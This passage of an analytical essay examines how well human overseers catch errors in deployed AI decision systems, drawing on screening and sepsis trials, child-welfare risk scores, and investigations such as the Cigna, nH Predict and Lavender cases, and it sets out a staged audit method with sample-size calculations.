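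The benefit depends on how often the system is wrong. With timers, a first judgement lowered overreliance by 15 percentage points. For every 100 puzzles, 40 of them with flawed advice, people would copy six fewer flawed recommendations and spend about 23 more minutes in total, or four minutes for each one avoided. If only five recommendations in 100 were flawed and people behaved the same way, avoiding each one would take 31 minutes. That may be worthwhile to prevent a missed cancer but not an unnecessary blood test.

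If the software prompts a nurse for her opinion only when it is about to raise an alert, she can tell from the prompt that an alert is coming. To avoid this, the hospital would have to collect opinions on patients without alerts too. Doing so for all 10,000 cases in the running example, at an extra 14 seconds each, would take 39 hours. The German mammography programme does not have this problem because its radiologists read every examination anyway.

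Delaying the advice lets the overseer look first without having to write anything down. A five-second delay on each of the 1,150 alerts would add about an hour and a half in total. If she still has to decide by the same deadline, the delay leaves her less time to weigh the advice. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that she would then follow it less, including when it is right.

Extra time helps only if people can use it to find something. When Haduong and Smith threatened to deduct 80 cents for each wrong answer, participants spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy barely changed.

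Under time pressure, people who received a random mix of no advice, advice before answering and advice after answering took 13 seconds longer per puzzle than people who always received advice before answering. They copied fewer flawed recommendations but scored no better. Without timers, people in the mixed group relied more on advice given before they answered than people who always received it then, which researchers call a scarcity effect.

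Choosing which cases require people to answer before seeing the AI's advice may work better than mixing the two procedures at random. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who overrelied more on the AI and those who overrelied less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the first group scored 70% when they had to answer first and 55% when they saw the advice first. The second group was no more accurate when answering first, and took longer. People's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the next ten, so a hospital could in principle reserve the slower procedure for hard cases and for staff who tend to follow wrong advice. But this analysis was exploratory, and the experiment did not test such a policy.

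Better information may improve accuracy without slowing decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found that showing the reasoning behind automated advice led to more accurate use and faster correct decisions. In the earlier experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, however, more transparent advice improved accuracy but did not reduce the loss from having 12 seconds instead of 25.

### What a countdown leaves out

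Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure in a hospital comes from the number of cases waiting. Staff can go quickly through easy cases and save time for hard ones, as the German radiologists did. A ten-second limit on every image prevents this, so it may exaggerate the errors people make on hard cases. It also leaves out the delays in real queues, where every minute spent on a false alert makes another patient wait.

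Participants in the countdown experiments usually had one task and expected the next case, whereas a nurse may be preparing an injection when an alert appears. She has to remember who the patient is, decide what to do and then return to the injection without making a mistake. The experiments measure errors in answering the alert, but not errors in the work it interrupts.

The sessions were also too short to produce much fatigue or habit. Each pathologist did less than two minutes of timed work with the AI, with ten seconds for each of ten images. The alien puzzles lasted 20 minutes. Neither task resembles working at the end of a night shift or responding to an alert after 99 others that needed no action.

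The AI systems in these experiments made errors far more often than most deployed systems do. The hotel-review AI was wrong half of the time, and the pathology AI was highly accurate on only about half of the images. Frequent errors give people a reason to check outputs, so a time limit can reduce checking by more. If a limit halved the share of outputs people check, that share would fall by 30 percentage points for participants who normally check 60%, but by only 5 for staff who have grown used to a reliable system and check 10%. These experiments could therefore exaggerate the effect of a time limit.

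## Deployed systems: trials, usage logs and investigations

Records of deployed systems reflect the queues, interruptions and consequences that experiments leave out. A randomised trial can show whether people fare better when staff have the system, but usually not how staff responded to its errors. Usage logs record how staff responded, but often not what the correct answer was. Investigators can reconstruct individual decisions in detail, but they usually choose cases because something went wrong.

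### Missed cancers in mammography screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden is unusual because it counted the cases that everyone missed. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination, and it also marked suspicious areas for them. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

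| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as they had aimed to. The observed rate was lower with AI, but they did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

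The gain in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Together with the sensitivities, these numbers imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. So radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up between screenings. Most of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have caused harm, but all 65 count towards the higher sensitivity. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those confined to the milk ducts, which are more often harmless.

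AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, operators determine the size of such savings by choosing which examinations get a single reader. With AI, recall rates fell by 20% in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The paper attributes such differences to the threshold and to how each programme settles disagreements between readers.

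MASAI tested a whole procedure, so its results cannot show how a radiologist responds to a wrong mark. The German programme's records are more useful here because they count the alerts radiologists accepted and rejected. Radiologists received these alerts after judging an examination unsuspicious, and they accepted 1,077 and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Any cancer among the rejected alerts would have been found only if the other reader noticed it or the woman later fell ill.

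There were also 8,032 examinations that the software had tagged as normal but at least one reader referred for discussion. These referrals led to 20 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 400 examinations. Some of those readers were working without AI and never saw the tag, so the figure of 8,032 overstates how often radiologists overrode it.

Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the software, estimate that AI raised the cancer detection rate by 17.6%. But the radiologists chose when to use it, and the software classified a larger share of examinations as normal in the AI group than in the comparison group. The researchers adjusted for this, though adjustment is less reliable than assigning examinations at random.

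### Sepsis alerts and deaths

Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found only nine studies that compared a deployed AI system with usual care for adult medical patients. Staff using the systems generally acted sooner or made more diagnoses. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of them was randomised. That trial, in Taiwan, tested software that warned physicians when it estimated from a heart tracing that a patient had a high risk of death. Mortality within 90 days was 3.6% with the warnings and 4.3% without.

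For sepsis and general deterioration, the evidence looks like this:

| System | Comparison | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis flag with a message to a pharmacist | 598 patients, randomised | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 | The pharmacist may explain the gain |
| Thai emergency department alert | 574 patients, randomised by shift, against an older rule-based alert | 68.4% treated within an hour instead of 60.1% | Staff knew which alert they had |
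| TREWS | Alerts confirmed within three hours against the rest | Mortality 3.3 points lower | Confirmed cases may be easier |
| COMPOSER | Before and after launch | Mortality 1.9 points lower | Other changes at the same time |
| Advance Alert Monitor | Hospitals with the system against those still waiting | Mortality 16% lower in relative terms | The hospitals may differ |

The sepsis flag in the first row came from Epic's model, whose first version performed badly in the Michigan audit. A mediocre model can evidently still help if its alert reaches someone with the time and authority to act. In the Thai trial, replacing the old rule with AI cut the median time to antibiotics by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, in a department that was already quick.

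TREWS, the system mentioned earlier, estimates a patient's risk of septic shock. Suchi Saria and other Johns Hopkins researchers developed it. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* also links Saria to the company Bayesian Health. The researchers studied 6,877 patients at five hospitals whom the system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for recorded differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. That is a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies mortality of about 14.3% instead of 17.6%.

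These figures compare patients by what the clinician did after an alert. Every patient had an alert, so there is no comparison with patients who had none. Taj and colleagues rate the study at serious risk of bias because prompt confirmation may reflect a clearer diagnosis, a different course of illness or better staffing.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the alert saves nobody, and mortality is 10% among patients with clear signs of sepsis and 25% among the others. If clear cases make up 70% of the promptly confirmed group and 48% of the rest, mortality will be 14.5% in the first group and 17.8% in the second, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. There is some reason to suspect such a difference in the mix of patients, because the logs show that clinicians at these hospitals more often dismissed alerts on septic patients who lacked the usual symptoms or were severely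 ill in other ways. A clinician who already suspects sepsis is also likely both to confirm the alert and to order antibiotics, so the faster treatment that followed confirmation does not establish that the alert helped either.

TREWS may still be effective. To find out, researchers would have to compare all flagged patients, whatever the clinician did, with similar patients whose alerts nobody saw.

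COMPOSER's researchers compared 6,217 septic patients before and after its launch in San Diego, using a model of what would have happened without it. They avoided comparing prompt clinicians with slow ones, but had no comparison hospital to help separate COMPOSER's effect from other changes over the same period. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) cites a study by Verma and colleagues that illustrates how much a comparison hospital or ward can matter. They found lower mortality after the launch of another alert, but once they adjusted for the trend among patients outside the programme, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The review also cites a trial by Scott and colleagues in which machine learning had no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

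The study of Advance Alert Monitor had a better comparison because 19 hospitals adopted the system at different times. The system also had a different kind of overseer, remote nurses who reviewed the scores and called the hospital's rapid-response team when they were worried. The first person to judge an alert was therefore not busy caring for other patients. This arrangement may matter as much as the model, but the study could not separate their effects.

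### A children's alert and a changing denominator

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two emergency departments where an alert interrupted the nurse and prompted staff to gather for a short discussion of the child. After the alert was introduced, the average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, though this difference could be due to chance. The first dose of intravenous fluid came 16.7 minutes sooner. The model predicted less accurately than its vendor had reported.

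Thirty-day mortality among children with recorded sepsis fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114). The difference is not statistically significant, and part of it may be due to an increase in recorded sepsis, from 28 to 34 per 10,000 visits. Mortality among recorded cases fell by 23%, but deaths among these children per 10,000 visits fell by only 6%, from 1.68 to 1.57.

One explanation is that the alert led staff to recognise and treat milder cases, which may have benefited those children but would lower the death rate even if the alert saved nobody. Another is that more children really had sepsis in the later period and faster treatment saved some of them. An auditor can't tell which explanation is right from mortality among septic patients alone, so they should always also ask for deaths among everyone the system screened.

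### Risk scores in child protection

Two randomised trials tested risk scores for American child-protection workers, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate or examine more closely. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports on one of them, which covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but their decisions about other children changed little. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment. This is encouraging, but the drop may partly reflect the foster placements themselves, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that prompted the report.

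In a trial of 4,681 cases, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) gave child-protection workers access to an algorithm while they were allocating investigations. Children had 29% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when workers had the algorithm. Hospital admissions are a stronger outcome measure than later child-protection reports because they do not depend on a child-protection worker's opinion.

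In early results from the trial, workers with access to the score became less likely to investigate families it rated as high-risk and more likely to investigate families it rated as low-risk, so they did not achieve the improvement by deferring to it. Grimon and Mills report that workers scrutinised other information more carefully, particularly information that the algorithm brought to their attention. An auditor who checked only how often workers agreed with the score would have concluded that the tool had failed.

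### What an override rate can prove

At one large American health system, staff acknowledged 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026). At the TREWS hospitals, clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of alerts. Neither figure shows whether the clinicians were right, so the two rates are not enough to conclude that the first group was neglectful or the second diligent.

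Unless staff act on a smaller share of alerts than the PPV, an override rate cannot prove that they dismissed any true ones. In the 10,000-case example, 180 of the 1,150 alerts are true, a PPV of about 16%. If staff act on 399 alerts, those could include all 180 true ones or none, and the log would look the same. If they act on only 13%, or about 150 alerts, they must have dismissed at least 30 true ones. Even then, they may have treated some of those patients without clicking on the alert.

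Response times have a similar limit, since a minute on the screen may mean careful thought or a telephone call about something else.

The TREWS logs are more informative because researchers later matched them to records of who had sepsis. Between April 2018 and March 2020, clinicians judged alerts on 28,243 patients:

| | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis in the record | 5,388 | About 2,200 |
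| No sepsis in the record | About 5,260 | About 15,400 |

Clinicians confirmed 71% of the true alerts and about 25% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. Their review raised the PPV from 27% among the alerts they judged to 51% among those they confirmed, but they also rejected the alerts for almost three in ten of the septic patients whom the system had correctly flagged. The true d′ may be lower, because confirming an alert leads to tests and treatment that can help a patient meet the definition of sepsis.

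Responses to alerts also varied with workload. Clinicians were less likely to judge an alert within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous day, and more likely to dismiss alerts on septic patients during evening and night shifts. They were more likely to respond if they had recently used the system. These are associations, and night shifts differ from day shifts in more than workload, but the results are consistent with the experiments in which people short of time checked less.

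Developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer and ask permission before certain steps, have begun to publish approval rates as well. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. If 3% of the requests deserved a refusal, the 7% that users refuse could include all of those or none. Anthropic also found that experienced users let the agent work without asking in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but interrupted it more often. Experienced users may have become careless about approvals, or they may have found that watching the work is a better check than answering each request, and the approval rate alone is consistent with either explanation.

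### Miscalculated scores on a child-welfare hotline

A fault in a deployed system can serve as a natural experiment if someone later works out what the output should have been. That happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide whether to send a report of possible maltreatment for investigation. Since August 2016, software has given them a score from 1 to 20 based on administrative records. The software predicts each child's risk of removal from the home and of another report, combines the two predictions, and displays the highest result for any child in the case. If a child's predicted risk of removal scores 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

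The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared both versions with the workers' decisions. Workers had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

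Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a longer paper under the same main title, confirmed this with a different statistical method. When the displayed score was too low, workers still sent cases for investigation, avoiding the omission errors expected from automation bias. They showed a slight automation bias when closing the report required approval. Racial and socioeconomic disparities did not change after the tool was introduced, and were much smaller than they would have been if the county had followed the algorithm alone.

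Workers could do this because they had heard the caller's account and could open the administrative records that the software had failed to count. A worker who saw several earlier reports in a family's file had good reason to doubt a low score. Most of the errors were also mild, so workers seldom faced an absurd recommendation.

The researchers counted a displayed score as wrong if it differed from the recalculated score, which is itself only an estimate of risk. They showed that workers noticed information the displayed score had missed, but did not show that the children in the overridden cases were in more or less danger than the displayed score indicated. Some scores also differed because the case had changed, for example when staff identified a different adult as the suspected perpetrator.

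Fogliato and colleagues compare their results with those of Bushway and colleagues, who studied mistaken sentencing recommendations given to judges in Maryland. The judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations for violent offences, but became more lenient when the recommendations were mistakenly low. So even professionals with the full case file correct some kinds of error better than others.

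### Four investigations

Official inquiries, journalists and lawsuits have described much worse cases. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 on Patriot air-defence missiles in the 2003 Iraq war, and a British military board of inquiry examined one of the shootdowns. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from the health insurer Cigna. Later that year, patients' families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that they said marked people in Gaza as suspected militants.

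| Case | Time per decision | Stated error rate | Basis of the account | Operator's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | About one minute in the British case | Two of 11 engagements destroyed friendly aircraft | Official inquiries | Accepts that its crews shot down both aircraft |
| Cigna | 1.2 seconds on average | None | Internal documents and former employees | Says the process is not AI and does not deny care |
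| nH Predict | None stated | Over 90% of appealed denials reversed | Allegations in a lawsuit | Says the tool does not make coverage decisions |
| Lavender | About 20 seconds | About 10% | Six anonymous intelligence officers | Says it is a database and that analysts verify every target |

Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. They also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. The Defense Science Board found that the system's operating method was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in Iraq, more than 4,500 for each missile engaged. If the system mistook an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real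 ones.

The British inquiry found that the crew saw a symbol for an incoming anti-radar missile and received no friendly identification signal, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. Their training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. They had little independent evidence for overriding the software, so it is too simple to say that they failed to override it. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and a shared picture of the airspace.

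Cigna's software checked whether the diagnosis on each medical claim was one for which the company would pay for the test or procedure. Doctors then signed off on the mismatches in batches. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, which at 1.2 seconds each comes to 100 hours of doctors' time. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours. The doctors cannot have read the patients' files. This does not prove that the denials were wrong, since a simple rule may be enough for many routine claims. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process speeds up payment and applies only after treatment, so nobody is refused care, but a patient could still receive the bill.

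The 90% figure for nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not the share of all predictions that were wrong. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would check the other 9,980. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest is probably lower, but illness and lack of money also keep people with good cases from appealing.

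The news site STAT reported a more revealing allegation, that managers told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict had estimated. Employees with such a target have a reason to follow the estimate no matter how much time they have to review it. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps to plan care and that its doctors decide coverage under Medicare's rules. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff would make the decisions. The judge did not rule on the tool's accuracy.

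According to *+972 Magazine*, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and the 10% error rate came from the army's own check of several hundred of them. If both figures are right, the list contained about 3,700 people with little or no connection to a militant group. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of how many people it attacked by mistake. Officers said they used their 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check would catch a woman the system had wrongly marked, but not a male civilian with the same name as a militant.

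The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers' accounts and the army's reply could both be accurate if officers did not follow the rules. No outside body has published an audit of the list or of the time officers spent on it, so the figures come only from the officers' testimony.

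### How the field compares with the laboratory

Overseers with their own sources of information often catch more errors than the experiments would suggest. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, whereas clinicians using TREWS confirmed about a quarter of the false alerts. The clinicians could examine the patient, order a test or wait an hour, while the participants had only a written case. The hotline workers had the caller's account as well as the score. In these systems, the overseers' errors overlapped less with the software's because the overseers had information that the software lacked.

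People also accept more advice that contradicts their own judgement when accepting it requires little of them. In the German programme, accepting an alert meant discussing the woman's images with colleagues, and the radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts on examinations they had just judged unsuspicious. Küper's dermatologists usually had to reverse a diagnosis to accept advice, and they corrected only 10% of their wrong answers after correct advice.

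The simulation in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) fits this explanation. Emergency physicians in Turkey judged chest X-rays, saw the AI's marks and then said whether they would order a CT scan. They chose a scan in 211 of the 339 cases (62%) where they had first missed a subtle collapsed lung. But the AI was right about every image, so the experiment did not test whether physicians would recognise a false alert.

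MASAI's results can be consistent with the laboratory finding that radiologists do worse on cancers the AI misses, because gains on the other cancers can outweigh those losses. Suppose there are 400 cancers and the AI misses 40. If readers' sensitivity on those 40 falls from 71% to 39%, as it did in Taib and colleagues' experiment, they miss about 13 more. If their sensitivity on the other 360 rises by 10 percentage points, they find 36 more, so the programme detects more cancers overall. Researchers could check for losses on cancers the AI misses by running it on the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers and counting how many it rates as low-risk in each trial group.

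If the allegations are correct, reviewers in the insurance cases had different incentives from participants in the experiments. The experiments usually asked people to find the right answer, and some paid them for it. Cigna's doctors reportedly approved denials in batches, and UnitedHealth's employees reportedly had a target that penalised disagreement with the system. Under those conditions, even an expert who can spot an error may have no reason to look for one. Researchers could test this in the laboratory by giving people enough time to check the system's advice and penalising them each time they depart from it.

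## Carrying out an audit and the rules that require one

An audit that combines stored cases, experiments and live records should start with the cheap and harmless steps, so a system that fails on stored cases never reaches a patient. The auditor should write down the stopping rule for each step before seeing any results.

| Step | Question | Data | Main measure | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
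| 1. Define the decision | What will the overseer do differently, and in how many seconds? | Observation of staff, timestamps in existing logs | Time per case, and false alerts staff would accept per true one | Stop if no action depends on the output or staff lack the time to respond |
| 2. Replay stored cases | Would the alerts have been worth acting on? | Past cases, using only the data available at each moment | Net benefit and calibration, overall and by subgroup | Reject if the whole interval for net benefit is below zero; collect more cases if it includes zero |
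| 3. Run in silent mode | Does the system work on live data? | Live scores that nobody sees | PPV, alerts per shift, missing inputs | Continue once the whole interval for the PPV is above the threshold |
| 4. Test the overseers | Can staff tell right outputs from wrong ones at working pace? | Cases with known answers, with and without the system | Acceptance of right and of wrong outputs | Redesign if staff decide better alone |
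| 5. Release in stages | Do people fare better? | Wards that start in random order | Outcomes among everyone screened | Pause at a limit on harm fixed in advance |
| 6. Monitor | Is all this still true? | A random sample that experts review | PPV and missed cases | Investigate at a fixed limit; end only when the system is retired |

### Describing the decision

Before testing any software, the auditor should find out whether the overseer is in a position to oversee it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own state (not being exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. Interviews with staff and managers can reveal whether any of these is missing. A claims reviewer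 whose manager penalises disagreement with the software lacks the motivation, however much time he has.

The overseer also needs to know what she is supposed to catch. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with narrower tasks, such as making sure that borderline answers got fair grades. These were small workshops about people's experience and did not measure how many errors participants found, but an overseer told only to "review all outputs" clearly still has to decide what to check in 15 seconds.

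The first step alone can be enough to reject a plan. In the 10,000-case example, investigating all 1,150 alerts would take about 34 hours. If the ward can spare only 17, staff will have to ignore half the alerts or investigate each one in half the time. In that case, the hospital should raise the threshold or find more staff before going further.

### From stored cases to silent mode

An auditor who replays stored cases should apply the lessons of the sepsis audits. She should define a true case in advance, count each alert on the screen once, and give no credit for alerts that came after clinicians had begun treatment.

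Stored data can be cleaner than live data. For example, a laboratory result may be stored under the time the blood was taken, even though it reached the record an hour later. In silent mode, the software can use only the data that has already arrived.

A silent test needs enough alerts for the auditor to tell whether they are worth acting on. In the 10,000-case example, the 203 alerts calculated earlier give an interval for the PPV that begins at 10.7%, just above a 10% threshold. With 100 alerts, the interval would begin at 8.6%, so the auditor could not tell whether the PPV was above the threshold.

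### How many planted errors a test needs

In the fourth step, staff work at their normal speed through cases with known answers, including some that the system gets wrong. The sample-size formula given earlier for sensitivity also works for the share of wrong outputs that staff accept. For an acceptance rate near 20% and a margin of 5 percentage points, it gives 0.16 / (0.05 / 1.96)², or 246 wrong outputs, which thirty overseers could cover by judging about eight each.

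That calculation treats all 246 answers as independent, but some people accept most advice and others accept little, so one person's answers are correlated. If each person judges m wrong outputs and the correlation between her answers is ρ, the test is only as informative as a smaller number of independent answers:

Effective number = total answers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Wrong outputs per person, with 30 overseers | Overseers needed, with eight wrong outputs each |
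|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 8 | 31 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 42 |
| 0.10 | 41 | 53 |
| 0.20 | No number is enough | 74 |

With a correlation of 0.1, 30 people would have to judge 1,230 wrong outputs in total to reach the precision that 53 people could reach with 424. With a correlation of 0.2, 30 people could never bring the margin of error below 6.4 points, however many outputs each one judged. Recruiting more overseers is therefore usually better than giving each one more cases.

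If the 30 people are the only ones who will use the system, however, the auditor doesn't need to generalise to other staff, and 246 answers are enough to describe their average. The result would stop applying as people left and new staff arrived. If everyone sees the same eight wrong outputs, the result may reflect those eight cases more than the system's errors in general, so each overseer should get a different selection from the system's real mistakes.

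A margin of 5 points is precise enough for the example. Of the 970 false alerts, 5% is about 49, and at a threshold of 10% these count as much as five or six missed true cases. But that margin applies only to the group. One person's acceptance rate, measured on eight wrong outputs, has a margin of 28 points, so a manager should not use the results to rank staff.

The test also needs correct outputs, or staff would soon learn to reject everything. Missed cases are the hardest to test at a realistic rate. In the example, only 1.4% of unflagged patients are true cases, so an overseer would have to review 590 unflagged patients to see eight true cases. At 20 seconds each, that takes over three hours. If the test raises the rate to one in ten, 80 patients and 27 minutes are enough, but the overseer may search harder than she would on a ward. The auditor could give a few people the longer version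 to see how much the higher rate affects the results.

To learn how much harm wrong advice does, the auditor also needs unaided decisions on comparable cases. If two separate groups each provide 246 effective answers and both rates are near 20%, the margin of error on the difference is 7 percentage points.

### Threat Image Projection

Airports already test screeners during live work. Their X-ray machines use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, she sees a message that the image was artificial, and if she doesn't respond in time, she sees a message that she missed one. The airport gets a running measure of detection, and the screener gets feedback that real threats are too rare to provide.

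*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) examines whether the records can measure one person's performance. It recommends pooling results over time, using a large and representative library of threats, and accounting for the difficulty of each image, since a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is much harder to find than a pistol lying flat. If 2% of bags contain a projected threat, a screener must check 12,300 bags to see 246 threats, which takes about 51 hours at 15 seconds per bag. An airport can collect that much data on each screener, but a San Diego nurse, who gets 1.65 alerts a month, would need more than twelve years to answer 246.

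Threat Image Projection measures whether screeners find threats, but not how they respond to wrong advice. An airport could adapt it by projecting an image of a bomb without the explosives software's red frame, to see whether screeners take a missing frame to mean there is no bomb.

The strongest objection to copying this in a hospital is that a false sepsis alert concerns a real patient, whereas an artificial bomb disappears when the message appears. If nurses accepted 20% of 246 planted alerts, they would start to act on about 49 patients who didn't need it. Someone would have to stop each response before it led to antibiotics and remove the alert from the record so that no one relied on it later. Investigating all 246 alerts would take only about seven hours, but that time would be taken from other patients.

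Planted errors can also change the behaviour they measure. A nurse who knows that some alerts are tests may dismiss a real one. And because frequent tests keep people alert, measured performance may be better than it would be without them. Airports run such tests partly for this effect, but an auditor who runs a test for one month and then stops shouldn't assume that staff will stay as vigilant. Staff may also reasonably object to secret monitoring, especially if managers can see individual results.

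Planting errors is easiest to defend in work such as reading mammograms, where software can withdraw a test case as soon as the radiologist answers. For bedside alerts, a simulation on the ward's own screens during working hours is safer, although staff will know it is a test.

### Release and monitoring

When wards start using a system in random order, the wards still waiting serve as a comparison, but a handful of wards will usually be too few to show a change in deaths. The limit for pausing should therefore also cover measures that change sooner, such as the time to antibiotics for septic patients who had no alert. If that time lengthens, the alerts may be taking staff away from other patients.

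After release, a small random sample can reveal a large change. Suppose a physician reviews 60 alerts a month, which takes ten hours at ten minutes per chart, and the hospital investigates whenever four or fewer prove correct. If the PPV remains at 15.7%, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in 32 months. If the PPV falls to 5.7%, as it did when the base rate dropped from 3% to 1%, the check has a 74% chance of detecting the change within one month and a 93% chance within two.

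The reviewer should judge whether the patient needed attention when the alert appeared, regardless of what happened later. The reviewer should also read the charts of some patients the software did not flag. A new version of the software, a new threshold or a redesigned screen is a reason to repeat the earlier steps, including the test of the overseers.

### What published frameworks ask about the overseer

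Several published frameworks cover parts of this sequence. *The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Liu and colleagues, 2022) guides an auditor through the ways a system could fail in a clinical task, the components that could cause each failure and the likely consequences. Liu and colleagues propose exploratory error analysis, subgroup tests and adversarial tests, in which the auditor tries to make the system fail. They want developers and users to share responsibility for the audit.

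TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for reporting research on prediction models, STARD-AI (2025) is one for diagnostic accuracy studies, and DECIDE-AI (2022) is one for small early studies of AI decision support in live clinical use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for human oversight in any field, with a template for auditors, developers and regulators.

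| Framework | What it asks about the human |
|---|---|
| Medical algorithmic audit | Where people fit into the clinical task and how an error could pass through them |
| TRIPOD+AI | Who the intended users are, what expertise they need and whether they must handle the input data |
| STARD-AI | Whether the people interpreting the test also had clinical information |
| DECIDE-AI | How users learned the system, how usable it was, how often they agreed with it and why they departed from it |
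| Gaube and colleagues | Who oversees the system, with what skills, authority, information and resources, and how they intervene |

DECIDE-AI is the only one of the three checklists that treats users as study subjects, but the agreement rate it calls for is the least informative measure of reliance. A checklist can also only require researchers to report what they did, so a paper could follow TRIPOD+AI perfectly even if no clinician ever saw the model's output.

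Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In real time, a radiologist might correct one AI-generated report. At the systemic level, a developer might notice drift over many reports and retrain the model. At the compliance level, a hospital officer might enforce legal or contractual duties. This division is useful because a person with 15 seconds can do only the first job, so the other two won't get done if an organisation assigns her all three.

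For monitoring, the template covers whether the relevant information is available and whether the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. For intervention, it covers whether she can act and whether any useful action is feasible. Applying the template to a hiring system revealed two designated overseers, each of whom might leave a problem to the other. Other applications covered air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These applications show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but they did not test whether filling it in reduces errors.

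Their definition is more demanding than the template because it is based on how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An organisation could complete the whole template and still have an overseer who, like the one in the 10,000-case example, adds very little to the net benefit of the alerts.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider, which develops a system, and on the deployer, such as a hospital, which uses it. The three articles most relevant here concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

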